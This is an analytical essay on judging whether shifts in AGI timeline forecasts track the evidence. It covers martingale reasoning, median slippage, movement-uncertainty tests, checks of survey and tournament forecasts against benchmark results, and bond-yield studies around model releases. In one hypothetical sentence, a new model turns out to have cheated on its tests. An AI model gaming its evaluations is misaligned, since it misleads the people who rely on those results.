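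The spending is documented, but we don't know how much of it is due to expectations about AGI. The companies also need data centres for products that customers already pay for, and some of the money has nothing to do with AI. An executive who expects AGI in 2060 might approve the same budget. Expectations more plausibly matter through investors, who have to believe in large future profits to accept such spending now, but this is an inference.

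Fear of a rival can also make a technology arrive sooner. The United States began its atomic bomb project partly because scientists feared that Germany would build a bomb first. Germany turned out to be nowhere near one, so a mistaken expectation helped speed up the American bomb. In AI, Google reportedly declared a "code red" after ChatGPT's release, which shows that companies react to each other's products. It is harder to establish whether they also work faster because they think a competitor is close to AGI, and nobody has measured how much a race has changed AGI's arrival date.

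Biologists slowed their own research in 1974, when a group of leading scientists asked colleagues to postpone certain genetic engineering experiments. Researchers largely complied until attendees at a conference in Asilomar, California, agreed on safety rules the following year. The delay was short, and the field was small enough for its leaders to know each other. The 2023 pause letter led to no comparable documented delay in AI. Forecasters still have to allow for a possible slowdown, which the AI Futures Project's forecast dates from August 2026 leave out. If a government slows AI down in response to such a forecast, a later arrival than predicted won't show that the forecast was wrong.

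Overly optimistic forecasts can also delay the technology they were about. In the 1950s and early 1960s, the US government funded research on machine translation, hoping for quick results. An official committee reported in 1966 that machine translation was slower, less accurate and more expensive than human translation, and most of the funding disappeared. In Britain, the mathematician James Lighthill concluded in 1973 that AI had fallen far short of its promises, and public support for the field shrank. Another collapse followed in the late 1980s, when programs that imitated human experts proved less useful than their buyers had hoped. Researchers call these periods AI winters.

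The funding cuts are well documented, and disappointed hopes clearly helped cause them. Their effect on when AGI arrives is much less certain. Some researchers left the field or avoided the term "artificial intelligence" for years, but computers kept getting faster because people wanted them for other purposes. Neural networks like today's need far more computing power than anyone could have bought in 1975, so steadier funding might have brought them forward by many years or hardly at all.

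## How can one tell whether a shift tracks the evidence?

A shift in a forecast tracks the evidence if its direction, size and timing match what the new information warrants. The hopes that led to the AI winters were too high, but people could only be sure of that afterwards. Nobody can check AGI forecasts against the outcome yet, but we can check whether a forecaster's successive forecasts are consistent with one another and whether they changed when the evidence did.

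### Probabilities for a fixed date

Suppose Erik gives AGI a 30% chance of arriving by 2035. He is 80% sure that next year's AI models will be able to run a month-long software project, and says he will raise his forecast to 40% if they can. These numbers are inconsistent. Even if he would drop to 0% otherwise, his forecast today should be 0.8 × 40%, or 32%. If he would drop to 10%, it should be 34%.

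A rational forecaster's probability today equals the average of the probabilities they might hold later, weighted by how likely each one is. Mathematicians call a series with this property a martingale. If Erik expects his probability to be higher next year on average, he has a reason to raise it now.

The rule is about the average change, so the direction can still be predictable. Someone who is 99% sure that a candidate won an election will probably be 100% sure after opening the newspaper. That likely rise of one percentage point is balanced by a 1% chance of falling to 0%.

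The rule also limits how often forecasts should move a long way. The chance that a probability will ever grow to *x* times its present size is at most 1/*x*, so someone who gives AGI by 2035 a 5% chance should expect at most a 10% chance of ever raising that estimate to 50%. If a hundred people say 5% and forty of them later say 50%, the group was probably too confident at the start. But if all forty reacted to the same surprise, their shift is much weaker evidence of overconfidence than forty separate surprises would be.

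In *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023), Joe Carlsmith applied this reasoning to the fear of an AI catastrophe. He had noticed that many people became more worried each time a new model came out, even when they could have predicted how good it would be. In his example, someone is 80% sure that GPT-6, then hypothetical, will be "scary smart". They would put the chance of catastrophe at 50% if it is and 10% if it isn't, so their estimate now should be 42%. But while GPT-6 is still an abstraction, they may say 10%. Or they may guess that a scary GPT-6 would raise their estimate only to 20%, which gives 18% overall.

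Carlsmith thinks he made this mistake himself. In a report on AI risk, he had put the chance of catastrophe by 2070 at 5% and the chance of sufficiently advanced AI by then at 65%. Together these implied less than an 8% chance of catastrophe if such AI arrived. When he imagined facing machines better than people at science and strategy, he expected to be much more frightened than that. He more than doubled his estimate soon after publishing it.

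Carlsmith's explanation is that people can believe something without it feeling real. Young men going to war might have said that the trenches would be horrible, and still been shocked by them. By 2020, researchers had described scaling laws, the regular way AI models improve with more computing power and data. Carlsmith knew about these laws and expected language models to improve quickly, but part of him was still surprised when he tried the new ones. Similarly, a paper about 25 AI characters living in a simulated village made him feel more inclined to think that we live in a simulation, although a friend had predicted such programs months earlier and he had agreed.

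Similarly, a person who correctly predicts the next model's abilities may still shorten their timeline when they try it. The shift alone doesn't show which forecast was better. Someone afraid of flying knows they will think a crash more likely once they are on the plane, but they shouldn't raise their estimate now. Carlsmith usually trusts his future self more, because he will have more information by then. He also thinks that people who find their old estimate was far too low should say "oops" and correct it at once, even if they can't point to any new evidence. A shift can therefore break the martingale rule and still improve the forecast.

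A rational person can expect to become more worried about something they think is unlikely. Carlsmith credits Katja Grace with the example of a boat on a river that has an 80% chance of leading to a waterfall. If there is a waterfall, it has a 10% chance of being big enough to kill the passengers, so their chance of dying is 8%. A mile downstream, they will see a sign only if there is no waterfall. They will probably see no sign, and their estimate will then rise to 10%. A rise to 50% would be justified only if they also had evidence about the waterfall's size.

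### Dates that slip without a mistake

When the AI Futures Project compiled the history of its AGI forecasts, it used median dates because it had more past data on them than on any other statistic. But a median date doesn't have to follow the martingale rule, so it can move later year after year even if the forecaster makes no mistakes.

Suppose AGI has a 7% chance of arriving each year, no matter how many years have already passed. The chance that it still hasn't arrived after *t* years is 0.93 to the power *t*, which falls to 50% after about 9.6 years:

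*t* = ln 0.5 / ln 0.93 ≈ 9.6

If a year passes without AGI, the forecaster still sees a 7% chance each year and a median wait of 9.6 years, so the median date moves a year later. After ten such years it will have moved ten years, and people will joke that AGI is always a decade away, even though the forecaster has been right about the 7% all along. Likewise, a radioactive atom that has survived for a thousand years has the same half-life ahead of it as a new one.

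The probability of arrival by a fixed date does obey the rule. At the start, this forecaster gives AGI a 51.6% chance of arriving within ten years. After a year without it, the chance of arrival by the same date is 48.0%. There was also a 7% chance that AGI would arrive in that first year, which would have raised the probability to 100%. The weighted average of the two outcomes is 0.07 × 100% + 0.93 × 48.0% = 51.6%, the same as the starting probability.

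How far a median should slip depends on the rest of the distribution. The table shows what happens after a year in which the only news is that AGI hasn't arrived:

| What the forecaster believes | Median wait before | Median wait after | Median date moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI will arrive within 20 years, and every moment is equally likely | 10 years | 9.5 years | Half a year later |
| The chance is 7% every year | 9.6 years | 9.6 years | 1 year later |
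| The yearly chance is constant but unknown, and looks like 1 in 15 | 14 years | 15 years | 2 years later |

The last row uses a simple version of the model in Coefficient Giving's *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*. As Epoch AI's *Grokking semi-informative priors* explains, the model treats each calendar year as an attempt to build AGI with the same unknown chance of success, so each failure is evidence that the chance is low. In this version, a failure reduces an estimate of 1 in *N* to 1 in *N* + 1, and the median wait is always *N* − 1 years. Each year without AGI therefore moves the median date two years later, because a year has passed and the median wait has grown by a year.

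Much larger slips are possible. The forecaster in the first example of a timeline gave 2028 a 25% chance and five later dates 15% each, with a median of 2033. If 2028 passes without AGI, the five later dates have a 20% chance each, and the median moves to 2040. The original forecast already implied this seven-year shift, though a critic who sees only the two medians might think the forecaster has lost confidence.

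To judge a later date fairly, we have to compare it with the date the old forecast implied if AGI hadn't arrived by now. A forecaster who still says 2033 after 2028 has passed without AGI has in effect shortened their timeline, and we should ask what evidence persuaded them.

### Movement and uncertainty

People who learn something should usually become more certain. If a forecaster keeps changing their mind by large amounts without becoming more certain, they are probably reacting to noise. *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2021) turns this idea into a test that works even if the tester doesn't know the right forecast.

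The test compares how much a forecast moves with how much its uncertainty falls. Movement is the sum of the squared changes in a probability *p*. Uncertainty is *p*(1 − *p*), which is highest at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. For a rational forecaster, the two should be equal when averaged over many questions.

For example, the probability of getting two heads in two coin tosses starts at 25%, so the initial uncertainty is 0.25 × 0.75, or 0.1875. After both tosses, the result is known and the uncertainty is zero. If the first coin lands tails, the probability falls to 0%, a movement of 0.25², or 0.0625. If it lands heads, the probability rises to 50% and then goes to 100% or 0%, a total movement of 0.25² + 0.5², or 0.3125. Each case happens half the time, so the average movement is 0.1875, equal to the initial uncertainty.

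Now suppose a forecaster's probability of AGI by 2035 goes from 30% to 50%, then 35%, then 60%:

| Change | Squared change |
|---|---|
| +20 points | 0.0400 |
| −15 points | 0.0225 |
| +25 points | 0.0625 |
| Total movement | 0.1250 |

The forecaster's uncertainty was 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 at the start and 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 at the end. It rose by 0.03, although their forecast had changed a lot.

This one path proves nothing, because movement and uncertainty have to match only on average. In the coin tosses they never match on any single run, even when someone updates correctly. The forecaster may have seen an impressive new model, then learned that it had cheated on its tests, and then seen a better one. Under the simplest limit that Augenblick and Rabin derive, a path that starts at 30% needs a movement of at least 4.2 before we can reject rational updating at the usual 5% level. That would take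 27 swings of 40 points each. It is even harder to prove from one path that a forecaster moved too little, since a rational forecaster can sometimes reach near certainty in many tiny steps.

The test becomes useful with many paths. In a 2019 version of their paper, Augenblick and Rabin applied it to forecasts of nearly 300 geopolitical events by more than 3,000 people. On average, the forecasts moved 20% more than the fall in uncertainty justified. People whose forecasts moved too much on one question tended to do the same on others, so overreacting seems to be a lasting habit.

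For AI timelines, it is hard to find enough independent paths. As a rule of thumb, Augenblick and Rabin recommend a total movement of at least 3, which would take 24 paths like the one above. A hundred forecasters can easily reach that total, but if they all reacted to the same few product releases, we have only learned how people responded to those few events. It is better to use many different questions, such as whether AI will pass a given test, cure a given disease or do a given job by a certain date.

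The test also misses some serious mistakes. A person who says 10% every year and ignores all the news has no movement and no change in uncertainty, so they pass. Opposite mistakes can also cancel out. In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021) found in an experiment and in market data that people react too much to weak evidence and too little to strong evidence. Someone who overreacts to every demonstration video but hardly notices a decade of steady progress could have a normal amount of movement overall.

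This test requires knowing how uncertain a forecaster was, as well as the dates they gave. If someone's mean date moves from 2040 to 2035, the change is small if their forecast had a standard deviation of fifteen years, but very large if it had a standard deviation of six months. Augenblick and Rabin prove that any series of expected values could come from a rational person unless we know something about that person's uncertainty.

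### Revisions that repeat or reverse

If a forecaster raises a probability this month, that shouldn't help us predict whether they will raise it again next month. Nordhaus tested this in *Forecasting Efficiency* (1987), using forecasts of the economy, energy use and oil prices. In 50 of 51 tests, forecasters tended to revise in the same direction as before, apparently because they were absorbing news too slowly.

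The test is a simple regression:

this revision = constant + *λ* × previous revision + error

If *λ* is zero, past revisions don't help predict new ones. A positive *λ* suggests under-reaction, and a negative *λ* suggests over-reaction. *Information Rigidities* (Dovern, Fritsche and colleagues, 2014) points out that this test needs only the forecasts, not the outcomes. We can therefore use it before AGI arrives.

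Suppose new evidence should raise everyone's probability of AGI by 2035 from 20% to 60%, but in any quarter only half of a group's members look at the news. Those who look move straight to 60%, and the others stay where they were:

| Quarter | Group average | Revision (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 20% | |
| 1 | 40% | +20 |
| 2 | 50% | +10 |
| 3 | 55% | +5 |
| 4 | 57.5% | +2.5 |

Each revision is half as large as the one before, so *λ* is 0.5. *Information Rigidity and the Expectations Formation Process* (Coibion and Gorodnichenko, 2015) shows that in such a group the remaining error is on average *λ*/(1 − *λ*) times the latest revision. When *λ* is 0.5, the remaining error equals the latest revision on average, so an observer who sees the first rise of 20 points can predict that another 20 points will follow.

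But each person in this example changed their forecast only once, by the right amount. The group's average moves slowly because its members pay attention at different times. An average can also move slowly when everyone follows the news but sees only a noisy version of it, and so sensibly moves just part of the way at a time. Dovern and colleagues think this second explanation better fits growth forecasts for 36 countries, where the averages adjusted much more slowly than the individual forecasts, which people revised quite often. A survey median that drifts earlier for several years is therefore weak evidence that any individual respondent updates too little.

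Reversals suggest the opposite mistake, overreaction. If the evidence justifies a rise from 20% to 40%, but the group goes to 60% before coming back, its revisions are +40 and −20 percentage points. Random noise can produce the same pattern, as when someone types 35% instead of 30% and corrects it the next day. *Is Metaculus Slow to Update?* reports that, across about a thousand yes-or-no questions on the platform, a rise one day was usually followed by a fall the next. This was probably noise, because questions with many predictions instead showed slight momentum, which was gone after two days.

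Revisions that reflect only the passage of time can also look like under-reaction. A comment on the Metaculus analysis describes someone who rolls a ten-sided die once a day and asks whether a zero will come up within ten days. The chance is about 65% at the start. If no zero appears, it falls to 61%, then 57%, and eventually to 0%. These revisions are all downward and all correct. Over many such games, the jumps to 100% when a zero comes up balance the falls.

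AGI can arrive for the first time only once, and by most forecasters' definitions it hasn't yet. To tell whether a forecaster has revised their view, we therefore have to subtract the fall that their own distribution predicts from the change in their forecast. A forecaster who gives AGI a constant 7% chance of arriving each year should put the probability that it arrives by a date ten years away at 51.6%. After a year without AGI, their probability for that same date should fall to 48.0%. If they say 50% instead, they have revised their forecast upward by two points, even though their stated probability fell.

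Even after this correction, a few revisions can't show much. If four revisions were independent and each was equally likely to lengthen or shorten the timeline, all four would go the same way one time in eight. A forecaster who shortens their timeline four times in a row may be slow to learn, or AI may have surprised them four times.

### When the evidence came out

Another way to judge a shift is to write down when each piece of evidence became available and compare this with when forecasts moved. Suppose a company publishes a model's test results in March and releases the same model as a popular product in September. A survey asks the same people about AGI by 2035 throughout the year:

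| Month of survey | Average probability | What had just happened |
|---|---|---|
| February | 30% | |
| April | 32% | Test results |
| August | 31% | |
| October | 45% | Product release |

Almost all of the shift came after the release. If these people learned nothing from the product that wasn't in the March results, they reacted about six months late. But they may have learned something new in September, for example that the model was reliable in everyday work or that millions of people would pay for it.

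We could separate these explanations by looking at people who had been using the model since March. The only new information they got in September was about its popularity. If their timelines hardly changed, while those of people who had never tried the model changed a lot, the shift was probably a late reaction to the model's abilities. If both groups' timelines changed by the same amount, they may have learned from the sales figures, or the excitement may have affected everyone.

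It also helps to ask forecasters about several milestones. A better coding agent should change forecasts about software jobs more than forecasts about robots that fold laundry. If both forecasts shift equally, the general mood is a likely cause, unless the forecasters can explain how better software would soon lead to better robots.

A shift that fails the timing test because it came late can still make people's forecasts more accurate. Coibion and Gorodnichenko found that American inflation forecasters normally behaved as if they updated their information only every six or seven months. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, which nobody could overlook, this delay almost disappeared. A famous AI product might similarly get people to look at evidence they had neglected.

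Moving early doesn't prove good judgement either. Suppose most forecasters correctly give each of ten events a 90% chance, while Faye gives each 99%. Nine of the events happen. As each of those nine approaches, the others raise their forecasts toward Faye's, so she seems to have been ahead of them nine times out of ten. But the average squared error of her initial forecasts is 0.098, compared with 0.090 for the others, because she was badly wrong about the tenth event. Someone who expected AGI soon, before that view was popular, may have seen the evidence early or may always have been overconfident.

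The best protection against hindsight is to record beforehand which results would change a forecast and by how much. Erik promised to move his forecast to 40% if AI could run a month-long project, and this revealed a mistake in his forecast before the models came out. If he had said nothing until afterwards, he could have called almost any change reasonable.

### What remains in dispute before AGI arrives

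Two people can pass all of these tests and still disagree. Suppose Gus and Hana both give AGI by 2035 a 20% chance, and then an AI model makes a major mathematical discovery. Hana thinks such a discovery is three times as likely if AGI will arrive by 2035 as if it won't, so her odds rise from 1:4 to 3:4, a probability of 43%. Gus thinks mathematics is a special case because computers can check proofs. He considers the discovery equally likely either way, so he stays at 20%. Both have reacted at the right time and by the right amount, given what each thinks the discovery means.

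We could compare two weather forecasters by checking their forecasts against thousands of days. AGI will have only one arrival date, which is weak evidence of who forecast better. If it arrives in 2034, Hana will have the better score, but Gus's forecast could still have been reasonable, because events with a 20% chance do happen. The two may not even agree that AGI has arrived if Gus's definition includes physical work and Hana's doesn't.

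Gus and Hana can make some progress by finding nearer events they disagree about. Gus might say that AI won't be able to run a small business in two years unless AGI is close, while Hana thinks it will be able to whether or not AGI is close. If AI succeeds, Gus's own reasoning requires him to shorten his timeline, while Hana can keep hers. But this works only if both agree beforehand that running a business is evidence about AGI. If Gus decides afterwards that it was another special case, no test of his past forecasts can prove him wrong.

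## Have the shifts tracked the evidence so far?

Most groups have moved their AGI dates earlier since 2022, and AI has usually progressed faster than they expected, so the direction of the shift looks right. The timing is harder to defend, because AI researchers seem to have reacted slowly, and some of the best-known forecasters lengthened their timelines in 2025 and then reversed much of the change within months. Nobody can yet say whether the shifts were the right size, because the forecasts that can be checked so far are about test scores and revenue rather than AGI.

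### Forecasts that have come due

Some of the worst misses come from the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament on existential risk, which ended shortly before ChatGPT came out. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, 169 people took part, and 38 of their questions had answers by mid-2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities they had assigned to what AI went on to achieve:

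| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Mathematical Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

If the four outcomes had been independent, the superforecasters' probabilities for them would multiply to about 1 in 32,000. But anyone who failed to foresee how quickly language models would improve was likely to get all four wrong, so the errors are closer to one large mistake than to four separate ones. The participants weren't pessimistic about technology in general, since they expected green hydrogen to become much cheaper than it did and machines to capture far more carbon dioxide from the air than they did.

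Forecasters have sometimes, but not always, underestimated the pace of AI progress. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* reviewed the 32 milestones in AI Impacts' 2016 survey and judged that researchers had got the overall pace "just right". But in a Metaculus tournament with cash prizes, forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks, according to an analysis published by Open Philanthropy.

The AI Digest's forecasts for 2025 were much better. Epoch AI compared the medians with the results on five benchmarks:

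| Benchmark | Best score at the start, including o3 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

These respondents were unusual, since half of them expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2030. Even so, they underestimated performance on Cybench by 20 percentage points and the companies' revenue by almost half. The survey had given them an outdated starting figure for revenue, $4.7 billion instead of about $6.4 billion. But the high end of the growth they expected was roughly a tripling, which would have brought the correct figure to only $19 billion, and the companies reached $30 billion. They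 overestimated public concern, expecting 2% of Americans to name computers or technology as the country's most important problem, when only about 0.6% did.

Experts on the LEAP panel did worse on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems. In a survey from 20 November to 20 December 2025, the median expert predicted a best score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, the median forecast for 2030, soon after the survey closed. A reader pointed out that the test had only 15 problems. The four best earlier models had each solved one, and GPT-5.2 solved five. The experts' forecasts were clearly too low, but a gap of a few problems is a poor measure of how many years they were off by.

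LEAP's time-horizon forecasts from spring 2026 are more informative, because we can compare them with a known trend. By 8 May the record at an 80% success rate was just over three hours, already within the 3 to 3.5 hours spanned by the three groups' median forecasts for the end of the year. The experts' forecast of 3.4 hours by the end of December implies a doubling time of about seven months, starting from an hour and a half when the survey began. The AI Futures Project had until recently assumed a doubling time of 5.5 months, which gives about 4.3 hours by the same date, and had just shortened this to between 4 and 4.5 months, which gives nearly 6.

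The typical panelist therefore expected progress to slow down. That could have been reasonable, and the model that exceeded the forecast, a preview of Anthropic's Mythos, was unusually far above the company's trend. But the 2022 tournament gave forecasters a reason to trust trends more, because its individual participants failed to beat a simple algorithm that extended the current trend across the questions with known answers.

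### Who was too slow, and who was too fast

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), Benjamin Todd compared several groups' forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress. He found that superforecasters and the public had been the most overcautious, and AI experts somewhat less so. Only company leaders had been mostly too optimistic, and only slightly. Todd suggests that when they predicted something within six months, listeners should have expected it in six to 18 months.

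That rule is hard to extend to AGI, because we can't tell from short-range forecasts whether leaders are early by a fixed amount or in proportion to the time they predict. If they are up to a year early, a forecast of AGI in three years means three to four years. If things take up to three times as long as they say, it means three to nine.

Todd also scored his own forecasts. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, but it reached 94% by September 2026. He gives two reasons why his forecasts were too slow. AI progress had sped up in 2024, and he wasn't sure this would last, so he often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. He had also assumed that a score that had risen from 2% to 4% would later rise from 10% to 12%, when steady progress would have doubled it again, to 20%. He says his forecasts improved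 after he corrected both mistakes.

AI has advanced in mathematics faster than most forecasters expected. In AI Impacts' December 2024 survey, the median researcher expected AI to solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. Todd had given AI a 7% chance of solving one by the end of 2027. In September 2026, OpenAI announced an AI solution to one.

Scoring forecasts before their deadlines overstates the share of mistakes that were too cautious. If someone predicts a score of 32% by the end of 2026 and AI reaches 94% in September, we already know the forecast was too low, but if someone predicts that AI will do half of all office work by the end of 2026, we can't call it too high until the deadline. This bias affects Todd's comparison and the LEAP results, but not the benchmark scores in Epoch AI's review, because that review was done after the year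 ended.

Most forecasters, including Todd, also correctly expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now.

### The pace of *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* is a useful test of the faster forecasts because it described events month by month. In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues estimated that events were moving 70% to 90% as fast as in the scenario. By that estimate, about 16 months after publication, the world was roughly where the scenario had placed it after 11 to 14 months.

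If that pace continues, the near-complete automation of coding that the scenario expected in early 2027 will arrive between mid-2027 and early 2028. Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder, November 2027, falls within this range. Revenue, however, has exceeded the scenario's projection. According to Todd, the scenario projected revenue of $38 billion a year for the leading company in September 2026, when Anthropic's annualized revenue was about $65 billion.

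The estimate favours the scenario, but it comes from the people who wrote it. Combining test scores, revenue and events into one speed requires judgement, and a critic might weight them differently. The scenario's most disputed claim is that AI will greatly speed up AI research once it can automate coding. A good match in the first 16 months barely tests this claim, because most of the speed-up comes later in the scenario. A forecast of the same progress up to 2026 followed by a long plateau would have scored about as well.

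### Direction, size and timing

The direction of the researchers' shift is the easiest to defend. Their date for HLMI moved from 2061 to 2042 in eight years, which is a bigger change than the 19 years between those dates. If they had given HLMI the same chance of arriving in every future year, eight years without it would have moved their date to 2069, 27 years later than the date they gave.

The four surveys each give an earlier date than the last, but this is weak evidence of under-reaction. They contain only three revisions, which would all go the same way one time in four by chance. The first revision was also only about two years, far too small to mean much in a survey where answers differ by decades.

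The other two may have innocent explanations. Changes in who answered may account for some of the movement, though probably not much. The researchers may also have reasoned well from what they knew. Those who answered in the summer of 2022 hadn't seen GPT-4, and those who answered in October 2023 hadn't seen o1. If AI then improved faster than they expected both times, they were right to shorten their timelines each time.

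Forecasts that can now be checked are better evidence of under-reaction. Experts underestimated AI's benchmark performance in the 2022 tournament, again in LEAP's late-2025 survey, and again the following spring. If they had fully adjusted after the first miss, their later forecasts should have been too high about as often as too low. The comparison is imperfect because the experts were different people and the later misses were partly due to the same cause, faster progress since 2024. But that progress had been visible for over a year by the time of the last survey.

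The researchers could read the same papers that led Metaculus users to change their forecasts in the spring of 2022, but their own forecast for HLMI had hardly changed by that summer's survey. They also seem to have reacted late, unless those papers mattered much more for Metaculus' easier milestone than for HLMI.

The AI Digest's respondents reacted much faster. Some entered their forecasts before OpenAI announced o3, and others afterwards. *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* reports that o3's 24% on FrontierMath had already beaten the earlier group's median forecast for the end of 2025, and that the later group gave much higher forecasts. The later group had a clear result on the exact test they were forecasting, which people forecasting AGI rarely have.

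### The swing of 2025

Several well-known forecasters seem to have made the opposite mistake and moved too far. Between April 2025 and January 2026, Kokotajlo moved his median date for AGI about 30 months later. Nine months without AGI could justify about nine months of that shift, and the other 21 came from a change of mind. By April 2026 he had moved the date about 18 months earlier, even though three more months had passed, so he had changed his mind by about 21 months in the other direction.

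This calculation is rough, since it assumes a constant chance of AGI each year and Kokotajlo's dates are approximate. Lifland's median reversed less completely than Kokotajlo's. During 2025, Metaculus users also pushed back their date for strong AGI by more than two years, and the passage of one year would explain only about half of that.

A reversal alone doesn't prove over-reaction. Part of the lengthening in 2025 came from correcting errors in the AI Futures Project's model, and part of the shortening in 2026 came from METR's revised measurements. Someone who followed the evidence carefully could also have lengthened their timelines when reasoning models turned out to be less useful for messy work than many people had hoped, then shortened them when coding agents suddenly became worth using.

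Still, general measures of AI ability rose quickly throughout 2025, and in the middle of the year AI reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Forecasters who already expected the medal had little reason to change their forecasts because of it. But anyone who concluded that year that progress had more or less stopped was reading too much into a few disappointments. The forecasters who moved their dates by a year or two are easier to defend.

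### From test scores to AGI

Most people expected AI to improve on benchmarks more slowly than it did. Whether their AGI dates are also too late depends on how they arrived at them. Suppose Iris and Jonas both expect AI to master the hardest benchmarks in 2030. Iris thinks AGI will follow two years later, in 2032. Jonas thinks AI will need another twenty years to learn everything the tests leave out, so he expects AGI in 2050. If AI masters the benchmarks in 2026 instead, both should move their dates four years earlier, to 2028 and 2046, and they will still disagree by 18 years.

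Epoch AI points out that the forecasters Eli Lifland and Ege Erdil disagree less about how fast test scores will rise than about what the scores mean for AGI. Erdil, a cofounder of the AI company Mechanize, has argued for timelines of several decades. In the 2025 survey, people who expected HLMI by 2030 were about as accurate as people who expected it later. The second group did slightly better, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

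The 2022 tournament produced a similar result for long-term risks. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between how accurate people had been about the near future and how likely they thought various catastrophes were by 2100. Although this finding is about risks rather than dates, it also means we can't yet use people's records on three-year questions to decide whose view of the distant future to trust.

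Benchmarks also leave out much of what a job involves. RE-Bench tests research skills, for example, but its tasks are tidy and give quick feedback, while real AI research involves millions of lines of code and many jobs running at once. Revenue is a more direct measure of whether AI can do real work, because customers pay for work they find useful. Forecasters with short timelines also underestimated revenue. But customers can spend $100 billion a year on AI that still can't do most jobs.

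The tournament will provide a more direct test in 2030, when it resolves a question about whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom has affirmed that AGI exists. Experts gave this a 9% chance, and superforecasters gave it 1%. Even a "yes" would partly reflect Bostrom's own idea of AGI.

### What interest rates should do

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argue that we can use real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation, to forecast AI, because bond investors lose money if they are wrong about the distant future. People have less reason to save now if they expect to be much richer in twenty years, and no reason if they expect to be dead. Borrowers then have to offer more to attract savings, so short timelines should raise real rates whether people expect AI to go well or badly.

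In the simplest version of the theory, the real interest rate is:

real rate = impatience + yearly risk of extinction + *γ* × expected growth

Here *γ* measures how quickly extra money loses value as people get richer. If *γ* is 2 and investors raise their forecast of yearly growth from 2% to 5%, the real interest rate should rise by six percentage points.

Investors who are unsure about AI should react much less. Suppose they see a 20% chance that in 30 years everyone will be dead or so rich that an extra dollar is worthless. A bond that pays out in 30 years is then worth 20% less to them, which raises its yearly yield by only about 0.7 percentage points. A 50% chance would raise it by 2.3 points. A modest rise in yields could therefore reflect a considerable chance of transformative AI, but inflation or government borrowing could easily hide a rise that small.

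To support the theory, Chow and colleagues compared real interest rates on inflation-linked bonds in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia with later economic growth, and found that higher rates tended to come before faster growth. They consider share prices a worse guide, because hopes of growth and fears of extinction push them in opposite directions.

When Chow and colleagues first made the argument in January 2023, real rates on 30- to 50-year bonds were low. They thought this was either because transformative AI was unlikely within 30 to 50 years or because investors were badly underestimating it. We can't tell which from interest rates alone. In a March 2026 Macro Musings interview, *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI*, Halperin was still discussing why interest rates didn't reflect Silicon Valley's hopes for growth.

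### Bond yields around model releases

*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) examines changes in bond yields rather than their levels. Its July 2026 revision covers 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or xAI released a major model. Yields on long-term US government bonds fell around these dates, by more than 0.1 percentage points for some bonds, and stayed lower for weeks.

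To check whether this was chance, Andrews and Farboodi picked random dates in the same years 5,000 times and measured the change in yields around them. For a window of 15 trading days on either side of a release, the p-value was 0.039 after allowing for the many types of bond they tested. For 30 days on either side, it was 0.132, which is no longer convincing.

They then divided the releases by whether Metaculus' median date for strong AGI moved earlier (17 releases) or later (13) around the same time. Yields fell clearly only around the releases where the date moved earlier, with p-values of 0.007 for the shorter window and 0.040 for the longer one. Investors and Metaculus users therefore seem to have responded to some of the same news, which suggests that the Metaculus shifts were more than noise.

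Yields fell after the average release, which is puzzling because Chow and colleagues' argument predicts that they should rise when AGI seems closer. In a simple economic model, the fall implies that investors either lowered their forecast of yearly growth by about 0.05 percentage points or came to think extinction or unlimited wealth less likely. If the whole fall came from lower growth forecasts, those forecasts would have dropped by about 1.5 percentage points over 30 releases. Andrews and Farboodi find this surprisingly large and discuss several other explanations.

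AI might make the economy grow while leaving some people poorer. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) quotes a paper by the economist Caleb Maresca that models this. In the model, AGI raises growth from 2% to 11% a year, yet the interest rate on safe assets falls to almost zero. If the gains go mainly to people who own risky assets, those who hold safe bonds may expect to be worse off and save more. Or AI could enrich people who already save much of their income, and they might put some of the money into bonds.

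AI might also make government debt safer. Kung, Lustig and Paron (2026), in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, calculate that an extra 0.1 percentage points of yearly productivity growth would raise US tax revenue so much more than spending that yields should fall by about 0.7 points. On that estimate, a 0.1-point fall in yields would require only 0.014 points of extra growth. The same fall could therefore mean investors expect either slightly faster growth or noticeably slower growth. But if lenders thought US debt had become safer, the price of insuring it against default should probably have fallen too. Andrews and Farboodi found no clear pattern in that price.

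The result also depends on which models count, which is a more serious problem. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2025) added models that anyone can download, such as Meta's Llama. Yields fell by about 0.1 percentage points around closed releases and rose by about as much around open ones, so the overall effect was close to zero. Björkegren also found no meaningful difference between releases that moved the Metaculus date earlier and those that moved it later. Investors may think that open and closed models will benefit different people, or the release dates may have coincided with other news.

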